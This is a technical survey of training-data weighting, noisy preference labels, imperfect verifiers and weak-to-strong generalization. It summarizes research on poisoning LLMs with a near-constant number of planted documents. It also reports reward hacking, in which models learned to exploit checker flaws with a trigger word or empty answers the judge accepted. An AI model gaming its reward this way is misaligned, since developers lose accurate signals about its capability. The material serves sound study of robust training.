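The first term is the same for every candidate, so the best example is the one with the largest difference between its loss under the current model and its loss under a model that has also learned from the holdout set. An example helps to predict the holdout set as much as the holdout set helps to predict the example. A wrong label is hard to predict from other data, so the difference is small for a mislabeled example.

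Retraining the second model at every step would take far too much computation, so Mindermann and colleagues train it once, on the holdout set alone. They call the difference between the two models' losses the reducible holdout loss. At each step they draw a large batch, such as 320 examples, and train on the 10% with the highest reducible loss.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, using half the images for training and half as the holdout set. Selecting by reducible loss reached 91% accuracy, random selection reached 85%, and selecting the examples with the highest loss reached 28%. On Clothing1M, their method matched random selection's best accuracy in 2 epochs instead of 50, and its final accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for random selection.

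These speedups exclude the computation used to select examples. Scoring 320 examples takes about 3.3 times as much computation as training on the 32 chosen ones, although other machines can do the scoring in parallel. *No Train No Gain* (2023) also lists the computation needed to train the second model and run it on the whole training set, which developers can spread over many training runs. On Clothing1M, the method used 2.7 times less computation than random selection, even including the second model. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) applies the approach to language models.

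Weighting whole sources takes less compute than weighting individual texts because the developer chooses the weights once, before the large run. It is also less precise, since a bad page in a good source gets the same weight as the rest of that source. But the loss on a single text is hard to interpret. *DomainPilot* (2026) lists four things that can raise it: new information, noise, a difficult subject, and the instability of losses on short texts. Averaging over a source reduces this instability. Other methods, such as the one in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026), use a target set to learn a weight for each example.

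### When a poor reference model misleads

A weak reference model can still be useful. On CIFAR-10, Mindermann and colleagues used a small reference network that was 11.5 points less accurate than the main model, and it sped up training at least as much as a larger reference network did. On Clothing1M, the reference model's accuracy was 62%. A reference model needs to do better on correct labels than on wrong ones, and even a weak model can do that for common kinds of example.

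The method fails when the reference model is weak on particular groups. Mindermann and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the 100 classes made up 80% of the data. Their method selected somewhat fewer images from the other 80 classes than random selection did, because the reference model had been trained on few such images and had high loss on them. They count this as a success if those classes are just as rare in deployment, but warn that the method could neglect minority groups. They suggest using an unbiased holdout set so that the selection accounts for all groups.

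The same can happen with text in a language that the reference model has hardly seen. A small share of a large dataset doesn't always cause this. DoReMi raised the weight of philosophy papers even though they made up only 0.3% of the reference model's training mix. That came to about 280 million tokens over the whole run, which was evidently enough to learn from.

Memorization can also make a garbled page look learnable. If the reference model has trained on the page often enough to reproduce it, the model's loss on that page is low. When Mindermann and colleagues had no separate holdout set, they split the training data in half, trained a reference model on each half, and used each model to score only the half it had not seen.

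### Sorting web pages by topic and format

DoReMi needs a list of sources, but most pretraining text now comes from general crawls of the web. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) divided such a crawl into groups by content. They defined 24 topics, such as health or history, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. They revised the definitions by having Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, classify sample pages and reading the results. Labeling the whole crawl with this model would have taken too much compute, so they trained two small classifiers, one for topic and one for format, to imitate it. The classifiers labeled 200 billion tokens.

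Automatically grouping pages by similarity sorted them mostly by topic and very little by format. The human-designed lists of topics and formats overlap little, so knowing a page's topic gives only a little information about its format.

To choose the weights, Wettig and colleagues adapted *RegMix* (2024), which trains many small models on random mixes, fits a regression that predicts performance from the weights, and uses the regression to find the best mix. They trained 512 models with 50 million parameters for each set of groups. The target was the loss on correct answers in two tests, MMLU (knowledge questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). The best mix for MMLU had much more science and technology, while the best mix for HellaSwag had more tutorials and pages about homes and hobbies.

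Topics and formats form 576 combinations, too many to search directly, so Wettig and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights. If science and technology gets 25% and tutorials get 20%, tutorials about science and technology get 5%. This assumes that the value of a format does not depend on the topic, which the small overlap between the lists does not establish. In practice, the method still improved on reweighting topics or formats alone.

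They then used these weights to select 29 billion tokens and trained models with 1 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests, with and without two popular quality filters. FineWeb-Edu rates how educational a page is, and DCLM-fasttext rates how closely it resembles a reference collection that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Weights | No quality filter | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
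|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 51.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| Adjusted for topic and format | 54.6 | 56.2 | 56.1 |

Two of the nine tests were used to choose the weights. On the other seven, the average gains were 3.2 points without a filter, 1.6 with FineWeb-Edu and 0.7 with DCLM-fasttext. The benefit without a filter therefore extends well beyond the two tests used to choose the weights, while much of the benefit with DCLM-fasttext comes from HellaSwag. Wettig and colleagues caution that the weights are sensitive to noise in the small runs and may not suit larger models.

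### What quality filters change

A quality filter changes the mix of topics and formats even if nobody intends it to. To measure this effect, Wettig and colleagues gave each combination of topic and format the same share of the data that it had after filtering, but chose the pages within each combination at random. This kept 84% of the gain in average accuracy for FineWeb-Edu but only 35% for DCLM-fasttext, so the choice of pages within each combination matters more for DCLM-fasttext.

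A clear recipe may score poorly for educational value, and a developer who applies one cutoff to the whole web will discard it along with spam. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu alone lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.5% to 56.0%, but combining it with the new weights raised accuracy to 62.5%. The weights fix how much text each cell contributes, and the filter then picks the highest-scoring pages within the cell, so it compares recipes only with other tutorials on similar topics. CARE protects small groups in a similar way, by using a stricter rule for changing labels in rare classes.

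### Mixing methods in 2026

The best-tested of the 2026 methods is probably Olmix, which the Allen Institute for AI developed while training Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, follow the same steps as *RegMix* but tested the choices within each step. For each task i, they fit a formula of the form

$$\text{loss}_i=c_i+b_i\exp\Big(-\sum_j A_{ij}\,w_j\Big)$$

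where A_ij measures how much source j helps with task i. Unlike DoReMi's update, this formula lets one source help with many tasks.

*Olmix* found that the small models used to compare mixes can be too small to predict how a larger model would rank them. Models with 15 million parameters or more ranked mixes much as a 1-billion-parameter model did, with a rank correlation above 0.89, but the correlation was only 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters, the size used in *RegMix*. The number of small runs has to grow in proportion to the number of sources, and *Olmix* uses three runs per source plus three more, or 75 for 24 topics. It also limits how often the final mix may repeat a source, which the earlier methods in its comparison did not do.

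Developers also keep adding and revising sources, and each change would normally require a new search for weights. Olmix can keep the relative weights of the unchanged sources. Suppose web pages, code and papers have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a developer adds a set of mathematics texts. She only needs to find the new set's share. If it is 20%, the others get 48%, 24% and 8%. This works less well if the new source affects the same tasks as an old one, as a second set of code would. In that case, the developer can recompute the old code's weight too.

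Chen, Murray and colleagues tested reusing weights over five updates that ended with 64 groups of text, using 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Reusing the weights improved performance by 11.6% over sampling each group in proportion to its size. This was 95% of the gain from searching for new weights after every update, and it required 74% fewer small training runs. The best reused mix reached the proportional mix's final performance in about a third as many training steps. However, proportional sampling is a weak baseline, and the comparison does not show how Olmix would perform against weights an experienced developer chose by hand.

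Other work tries to predict the effects of a mix. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that sources share a model's limited capacity, so the loss on one source also depends on the weights of the others, and the best mix shifts towards sources that are harder to learn. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) uses existing models to estimate how much each source helps with each task. At 30 million and 150 million parameters, its predicted best mixes beat its predicted worst mixes on all three test tasks. This is an easy test, since the predicted best mix for writing code contained mostly mathematics and code, and the predicted worst contained mostly books and encyclopedias.

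*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) addresses small sources that must be repeated several times during training, such as a German dataset of 1 billion tokens. Formulas that treated all tokens alike failed to predict the best mix. Choosing separately how many times to repeat each source worked better than the best mix that sampled the sources in proportion to their size.

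### Random noise and planted documents

Web crawls contain some gibberish, and filters miss part of it. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, measured the harm by adding sequences of random tokens to the training data of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. The loss on clean text rose by only about 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Part of this increase came from the noise taking up training steps that could have been used for clean text.

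Ru and colleagues explain the small effect by assuming that noise and clean text never share the same beginning. Under this assumption, the preceding tokens are enough to distinguish noise from clean text, so the model's predictions on noise need not affect its predictions on clean text. A model can also learn little from random tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so if all are equally likely, the lowest possible loss is about 10.8, roughly the loss of an untrained model.

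The type of noise mattered more than the amount when the models' features were used to classify texts. With simple linear classifiers, average accuracy was 71.2% for the model trained on clean data and 71.3% for the one trained with 20% random noise. Accuracy fell to 69.8% when the noise was concentrated on a narrow range of tokens, although this noise raised the loss on clean text less than the same amount of random noise did. The difference disappeared with slightly larger classifiers, so the evidence of harm is weak.

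These results provide little evidence about fluent text with false content. A page that gives the wrong date for a battle begins like a page that gives the right one, so the model cannot treat it separately as it can with gibberish. In the fine-tuning experiments on language models, wrong answers did far more damage than typing errors.

The share of bad text can also be a poor guide to its effect when someone has planted it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents needed to cause harm stayed nearly constant as datasets grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The share needed in the largest dataset was therefore about a fortieth of the share needed in the smallest, so adding more clean text is not a reliable defense. A few such documents would also barely change the average loss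 of a large source, so methods that compare whole sources are unlikely to reveal them.

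## Training reward models on unreliable preference data

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further so that it gives the kinds of answers people want. Many first train a reward model, which scores answers to prompts. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Reward models learn from preferences between two answers to the same prompt. One large source of these preferences is Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

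The usual training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded preference. If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, the model gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. The loss is then 0.13 if the dataset records a preference for A, and 2.13 if it records one for B.

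### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose that each recorded preference is the reverse of the true one with probability e. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the loss ℓ with

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\text{recorded preference})-e\,\ell(\text{its reverse})}{1-2e}$$

This is the backward correction that Patrini and colleagues tested, with a two-class noise transition matrix. With e = 0.2 and the scores above, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.13 − 0.2 × 2.13)/0.6 = −0.54 if the dataset records the true preference for A. If it records the reverse, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 2.13 − 0.2 × 0.13)/0.6 = 2.79. The first case occurs 80% of the time and the second 20%, so the corrected loss averages 0.13, the same as the loss on the true preference.

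The correction subtracts e times the loss on the reversed label, while label smoothing adds it. If 90% of people prefer A and 20% of votes flip, 74% of the recorded votes are for A. Ordinary training teaches the model to predict a probability of 74% for A, label smoothing lowers this to 64%, and the correction restores it to 90%.

Correcting for flipped preferences makes training less certain. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the fraction of preferences flipped, and shrinks with the square root of the number of preferences. To give the same guarantee as a clean dataset, a dataset with 20% of its preferences flipped has to be 2.8 times as large, and one with 40% flipped has to be 25 times as large.

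Their proof and experiments concern direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, but the corrected loss also works for reward models. In another group's tests, reported in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the correction recovered only part of the performance lost to random label flips. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 30%, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels 40.7% of the time for DPO, 45.3% with the correction and 36.8% with label smoothing, even though the correction and label smoothing were both given the true flip rate.

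### Why one rate cannot describe the votes

In practice, nobody knows the flip rate, and a single rate can describe very different datasets:

| Who votes | Average share of votes against the majority's choice | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of raters click at random, the rest vote carefully | 20% | Ignore the random raters |
| 20% are bots that always pick the worse answer | 20% | Reverse or ignore the bots' votes |
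| 20% sincerely prefer a different style of answer | 20% | Keep the votes |

The same flip-rate correction applies to all three datasets. In the third, it raises an 80% majority to (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6 = 100%, so the reward model is trained as if nobody preferred the other style.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several raters per pair and found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and traced over 75% of them to factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. For example, one rater may want a 50-word answer about necklaces while another wants 350 words.

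When raters disagreed about which of two answers was better, standard reward models still favored one about as strongly as when raters agreed. Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice did not fix this. A model from Zhang and colleagues that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer improved the AUC for distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones by 0.16 over standard reward models.

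Careless votes are hard to tell apart from sincere ones. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) asked four motivated students to rate answers to open-ended questions, and the students agreed very little. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. Yet careless votes can change rankings. When the researchers made 10% of the votes in an Arena dataset random, two of the three models they followed moved five places. Votes cast to promote a particular model moved all three by at least four places. Such votes also make the flip rate vary between pairs, because they are wrong only where the promoted model gave the worse answer.

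If the dataset records who cast each vote, a developer can estimate how reliable each rater is. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give rater s a reliability β_s between −1 and 1:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B\mid s)=\sigma\big(\beta_s(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

A careful rater has a reliability of 1, a random one 0 and an adversarial one −1. If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, these raters choose A 88%, 50% and 12% of the time, respectively. The method starts with rough scores for the answers, uses them to estimate each rater's reliability, uses the reliabilities to improve the scores, and repeats. It needs no trusted answers. However, reversing the sign of every score and reliability would explain the votes equally well, so we cannot tell from the votes alone whether most raters are honest or most are adversarial.

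A rater with unusual tastes would also get a low reliability estimate, because the model has only one set of scores for everyone. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that removing suspected spammers based on such measures distorts the distribution of labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes judging raters by their consistency instead, for example by repeating a question later, rewording it or changing the order of the answers. Someone who clicks at random would fail this test. A person who always prefers short answers would pass, but so would a bot that always follows the same rule.

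*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) takes another approach and gives each preference its own flip probability. When each pair has only one vote, these probabilities are as hard to estimate as instance-dependent label noise in image datasets.

### Learning weights from a target set

Driss and colleagues avoid modeling the raters. They use a target set of trusted preferences to learn a data weight for each preference in the training set. The weights should minimize the loss on the target set after training:

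$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;L_{\text{target}}\big(\theta(w)\big)$$

Here θ(w) stands for the parameters that the reward model ends up with when it trains with weights w.

To improve the weights, the method needs to know how a small change in each one would affect the final target loss. This derivative is the metagradient. For a single training step of size η, it is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_i}=-\eta\,\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla L_{\text{target}}$$

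where ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on preference i. A negative metagradient means that raising the weight lowers the target loss. For one step, this is the same comparison of gradients as in Ren and colleagues' method. Over many steps, a change in one weight also alters the parameters from which every later step starts, and the metagradient takes this into account.

Calculating metagradients through a whole training run for every update would take a lot of compute, so Driss and colleagues usually divide the run into 10 or 20 segments. They train the model for one segment, calculate the metagradient through that segment only, update the data weights and move on to the next. After the last segment, they reset the model and start another pass with the learned data weights. With 30,000 preferences in batches of 128, a pass has 234 steps, so each of ten segments has about 23. Segments of only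 one step worked much worse, which they suggest may explain some earlier disappointing results with data weights.

All weights start at 1. In some experiments, each update changes a weight by 0.1 in the direction that should lower the target loss. The weight of a preference that raised the target loss on ten passes in a row would fall to 0. An unusual preference that lowers the target loss would gain weight, even if most votes in the training set disagreed with it.

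Separate weights can't be used for new data, so Driss and colleagues also learn a rule that predicts the weight from the text. An existing model converts the prompt and the two answers into three embeddings, each a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text. The rule multiplies each of the 4,608 numbers by a learned coefficient, adds the results and a constant to get s, and sets the weight to log(1 + eˢ). The weight is always positive. For example, it is 0.05 for s = −3 and 2.13 for s = 2.

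Because the rule adds separate contributions from the prompt and the answers, it cannot detect whether an answer fits its prompt. It can learn that programming questions are useful or that a certain style of text is typical of bots, but it is poor at identifying a single wrong vote on an otherwise ordinary question.

### Results on Arena preferences

The training data contained 155,577 human preferences from Arena and 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity. Driss and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, choose the better answer in each human-labeled pair. Its choices matched the human votes 68% of the time. People often disagree about which answer is better, so not all of the other 32% are errors by Gemini.

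There were two target domains, STEM and Expert. STEM covers mathematics, science and programming, with labels from qualified annotators or from checks of mathematical correctness. It has 6,796 pairs for learning the weights and 6,796 for testing. Expert contains specialized prompts from Arena itself, with 3,000 pairs for learning the weights and 547 for testing. Unless stated otherwise, the reward model was a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

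A reward model trained on all the human preferences with equal weights had a test loss of 0.6631 on STEM, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.5572. This raised the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the preferred answer from 52% to 57%, a clear improvement, but the model was still uncertain about most pairs.

A separate experiment compared the method with attribution-based selection, which estimates how much each training example affects the target loss and keeps only the examples with the best scores. TRAK, one such method, compares each example's gradient with the gradient of the target loss, after adjusting for directions that many examples share. TracIn and influence functions use other estimates of the same effect. The table gives the test loss on STEM:

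| Method | Keeping 10% of the preferences | Keeping 90% |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 |
| Learned weights, keeping all | – | 0.578 |

Reward models trained on only 10% of the preferences did worse than guessing with all three selection methods. Selection may have caused this by changing the mix of examples. People had preferred the shorter answer in 40% of all pairs, but in 81% of the pairs that TracIn kept. A reward model trained on those pairs could learn to favor short answers. Driss and colleagues say they did not test whether this caused the high loss.

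The 0.578 here and the 0.5572 above come from different set-ups. Driss and colleagues describe 0.578 as 15% below the loss with equal weights, which implies a baseline of about 0.68, not 0.6631, so each result is meaningful only relative to its own baseline. Learned weights also had the lowest loss on the other three training sets in the comparison, beating the best selection method by 0.025 to 0.033. These smaller margins are less certain because the selection results come from single runs.

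Adding the 10,000 bot examples to the human preferences hurt performance when all examples had equal weight, especially when there were few human preferences. Learned weights restored performance in almost all cases, and the weights of the bot examples fell during training even though the method had no information about which examples came from bots. In the experiment with synthetic labels, training on 45,000 human preferences alone worked better than adding 110,000 of Gemini's choices with equal weight. Combining the two with learned weights worked best.

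A developer with trusted preferences could also train on them directly. Driss and colleagues compared three ways of using a given number of STEM pairs: training on all of them, using all of them to learn weights, or using 250 to learn weights and training on the rest. The third had the lowest test loss for every number of pairs they tried. So a small target set can be enough to learn the weights, at least in this domain.

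### Larger models and other objectives

Driss and colleagues also took the weights they had learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and used them unchanged to train reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Both the separate weights and the text-based rule improved on equal weights at every size. A rule learned on 45,000 human preferences and 5,000 STEM pairs still helped when they applied it to the full set of 155,577 pairs, most of which they had not used to learn it. DoReMi's source weights also carry over from a small model to a large one.

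The target need not be a loss on preferences. In one experiment, the aim was to rank language models in the same order as human votes do, using the average score that the reward model gives to each one's answers. Ranks change in jumps, so the researchers used a smooth approximation:

$$\text{rank}_i\approx 1+\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_j-s_i}{\tau}\right)$$

where s_i is model i's average score. Each model with a much higher score adds nearly 1 to the rank. A smaller τ brings the approximation closer to the true rank.

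With equal weights, the rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.541. Weights learned for the preference loss raised it to 0.565, and weights learned for the ranking raised it to 0.625. Training the reward model directly on the ranking gave only 0.325. In a repeat with nine different sets of held-out language models, the first three methods came out in the same order, with median correlations of 0.83, 0.88 and 0.95.

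### What the theory covers

Driss and colleagues also prove that using a target set to choose training data can work better than training on all the data and then fine-tuning on the target set. Their setting is linear regression with two useful features, many weak irrelevant ones, and more features than examples. The method in the proofs picks the fixed-size subset of the training data that gives the lowest loss on the target set.

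In the first result, half of the training labels are correct, and the other half are wrong by an amount δ whose sign depends on the second useful feature. The true label depends only on the first. Training on everything gives the second feature a coefficient of about 0.4δ, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove this bias. Fine-tuning on a few target examples removes only part of it. A large subset of correct examples has no such bias, and even four target examples are enough to find a subset that does about as well. As the training set grows, the error of the selection method approaches zero, while that of fine-tuning stays above

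$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\pi}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+n'}\right)^2$$

where n′ is the number of target examples and λ is the combined variance of the irrelevant features. With λ = 1 and δ = 1, this lower bound is 0.006 for four target examples and 0.00002 for a hundred. The theorem therefore guarantees only a tiny advantage with a larger target set, though the actual advantage could be greater.

The second result is that, as the errors become extremely large, the method selects only correct examples whenever there are enough of them to fill the selection. If the method chooses 400 of 1,000 examples and each of the 1,000 is correct with probability one half, the chance that fewer than 400 are correct is at most about 2 in a billion. In the third result, all the labels are correct but the inputs differ between training and target data. Selection helps by changing which features the model relies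 on. The proof uses target data in which one of two useful features varies less and less as the training set grows. When the two features vary equally, selection has no advantage over training on all the data.

These proofs assume an oracle, a procedure that always finds the best subset. There are about 10²⁹⁰ ways to choose 400 examples from 1,000, so no computer could check them all. The actual method trains a neural network by adjusting weights in small steps, and Driss and colleagues state that the theorems do not show that this finds the best solution.

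### Limits of learned weights

The method depends on the target set being representative and correctly labeled. If the set lacks people who prefer short answers, the method will tend to give their votes less weight, along with careless ones. The target labels can also be wrong. One part of STEM comes from PRM800K, a collection of labeled solutions to mathematics problems. According to work cited in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. The share of wrong pairs in STEM may be lower, since Driss and colleagues used only part of PRM800K.

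The weights can also overfit the target set. On Expert, with all the human preferences, the first few updates lowered the test loss but later ones raised it again. Driss and colleagues used 100 further trusted examples to decide when to stop, so a developer needs some trusted data that isn't used to learn the weights.

With 77,000 preferences, learned weights gave a better result than selection for the same compute only once the budget reached 58 GPU-hours, which is considerable for such a small model. Selection makes better use of a smaller budget, although the comparison leaves out the compute needed to find the best share of the preferences to keep. Reusing the learned weights for larger models spreads the compute spent on learning them across more models.

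Four of the seven researchers list an affiliation with Arena, which provided the human preferences and flagged the bots, and the other three list Hiddenweights. These ties make replication by others more valuable, though they don't make the results wrong. Other groups could repeat much of the work because most of the human preferences come from public datasets.

Evidence from other groups, each testing its own method, supports the general idea of weighting preferences by reliability, not this specific method. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports that its method, trained with up to 30% of labels flipped, was preferred 53% to 55% of the time over DPO trained on clean labels. That rate rose slightly with more flips, so part of the gain probably comes from something other than resistance to noise. Shejole and colleagues also report better results than existing methods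 when many raters were spammers.

### Automatic checkers that make mistakes

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker. The checker compares the final answer with an answer key, runs tests on a program, or uses another language model to judge the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model gets a reward of 1 for each answer the checker accepts and 0 for each one it rejects.

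Checkers make two kinds of error. A rule that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key says "1/2", which is again a case of mistaking an unusual correct example for a wrong one. A language model acting as a judge may accept a wrong answer because it sounds convincing. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of such errors, give these rates for one set of mathematics problems:

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
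|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, correct rewards much as the flip-rate formula corrects preferences. If the checker accepts a share ρ₀ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ₁ of correct ones, the corrected reward is

$$\hat R=\frac{R-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

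With ρ₀ = 0.05 and ρ₁ = 0.25, an accepted answer gets 1.36 and a rejected one gets −0.07. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

GRPO, a common training method, would cancel this correction. It generates a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them all by a positive constant has no effect. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their correction after this normalization.

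They also propose a forward correction that requires only ρ₁. It multiplies the update for each accepted answer by ρ₁ and for each rejected answer by ρ₁ − 1 (0.25 and −0.75 in the example). The multiplier averages 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers less likely, which makes correct ones more likely. To estimate ρ₁, a small language model rechecks a random sample of the rejected answers.

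According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when it used the true error rates, because the errors then depended on the question.

### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

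Models can often learn despite many random errors. In one experiment in the survey, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% accuracy with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Another model failed at 30%, so there is no generally safe error rate.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested how the pattern of errors affects training on programming tasks. Reversing all the test results in a randomly chosen 20% of answer groups lowered the average result by less than 1 percentage point, though the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing a group's results changes the sign of its update, so if each group is reversed with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At p = 0.2, the average update still points in the right direction but is only 60% as large.

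Errors in single answers did more harm than errors in whole groups. The best score was 0.900 without errors. With 10% errors, it fell to 0.891 when the researchers reversed the results of whole groups and to 0.864 when they reversed those of single answers. When language models predicted the test results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each of those figures comes from a single run. In the controlled experiments, the researchers introduced new errors each time the model saw a problem, so they did not test the effect of a checker with a permanent weakness.

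A permanent weakness in the checker can be far worse, because reinforcement learning rewards the model for exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the checker accepted correct answers and also any answer that contained a particular word. The model trained with this checker had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a correct checker. When the weakness worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. With a real language model as judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, and in most of those the model ended up giving empty answers that the judge accepted.

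Retraining that judge on the inputs that had fooled it prevented the collapses, but another search found new inputs that fooled it up to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found no method shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. One Qwen model gained 21 points on a mathematics test after training on completely random rewards, possibly because the test problems were already in its training data. Models from other families gained little or got worse.

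A checker's error rates can also change during training, because the model's answers change. In one study without an answer key, the share of wrong answers the checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. The same could happen to a reward model. Driss and colleagues measured losses and rankings on existing answers, so their results do not show whether a language model trained to raise the scores would produce answers that the reward model overrates. To find out, a developer would need people to keep checking samples of the language model's newest answers.

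## Training strong models on a weaker model's labels

For some tasks, the best available judge of an answer knows less than the model in training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run. They would make most of their errors on the parts that people find hardest to understand, so the errors would follow a pattern.

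Training methods are hard to test on such tasks because nobody can supply the correct answers needed to score the results. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI instead used tasks with known answers, and substituted a small language model for the human supervisors and a larger one for the system they supervise.

### Performance gap recovered

The experiment involves three models. The supervisor is a small model fine-tuned on correct labels for half of the data, and it then labels the other half. The student is a large pretrained model fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels. The ceiling is the same large model fine-tuned on correct labels. If the student does better than its supervisor, the result is called weak-to-strong generalization. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much better:

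$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it does as well as if every label had been correct. In a small test on ImageNet, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image network. The students were two networks that had learned from images without labels, and only a new last layer was trained on AlexNet's labels:

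| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58% |
| Vision transformer | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42% |

For the transformer, the PGR is (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6/18.3, or 42%. The transformer is the more accurate student but has the lower PGR because it had a larger gap to recover. PGR is also unreliable when the gap is small. If the supervisor scores 80% and the ceiling is 81%, a chance difference of half a point in the student's score changes the PGR by 50 points.

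### Results by type of task

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The table summarizes the results of plain fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, along with the change that helped most:

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
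| Chess puzzles (finding the best move) | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to about 40% when the two models were close in size | Training models of intermediate size in turn |
| Reward modeling on ChatGPT preference data | About 10%, rarely above 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers, without the preferences |

Students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting. On chess, however, larger students recovered less of the gap, and some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Reward modeling, the task closest to how developers use human judgments, had the poorest results. The extra training on answers raised PGR on that task by 10 to 20 points.

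Students also got worse if they trained for too long. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end. Finding that moment requires correct labels, and using agreement with the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop recovered only about a third of the difference. The decline could begin before the student had seen any example twice, so the student must have been learning a rule that predicts the supervisor's errors, not just memorizing individual wrong labels.

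### The confidence loss

To discourage this, Burns and colleagues mixed the supervisor's label with the student's own answer. The target for each example is

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{supervisor's probability}+\alpha\times\text{student's answer (0 or 1)}$$

where α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose that the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, while the student leans towards "no". With α = 0.75, the target for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so training now favors "no". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

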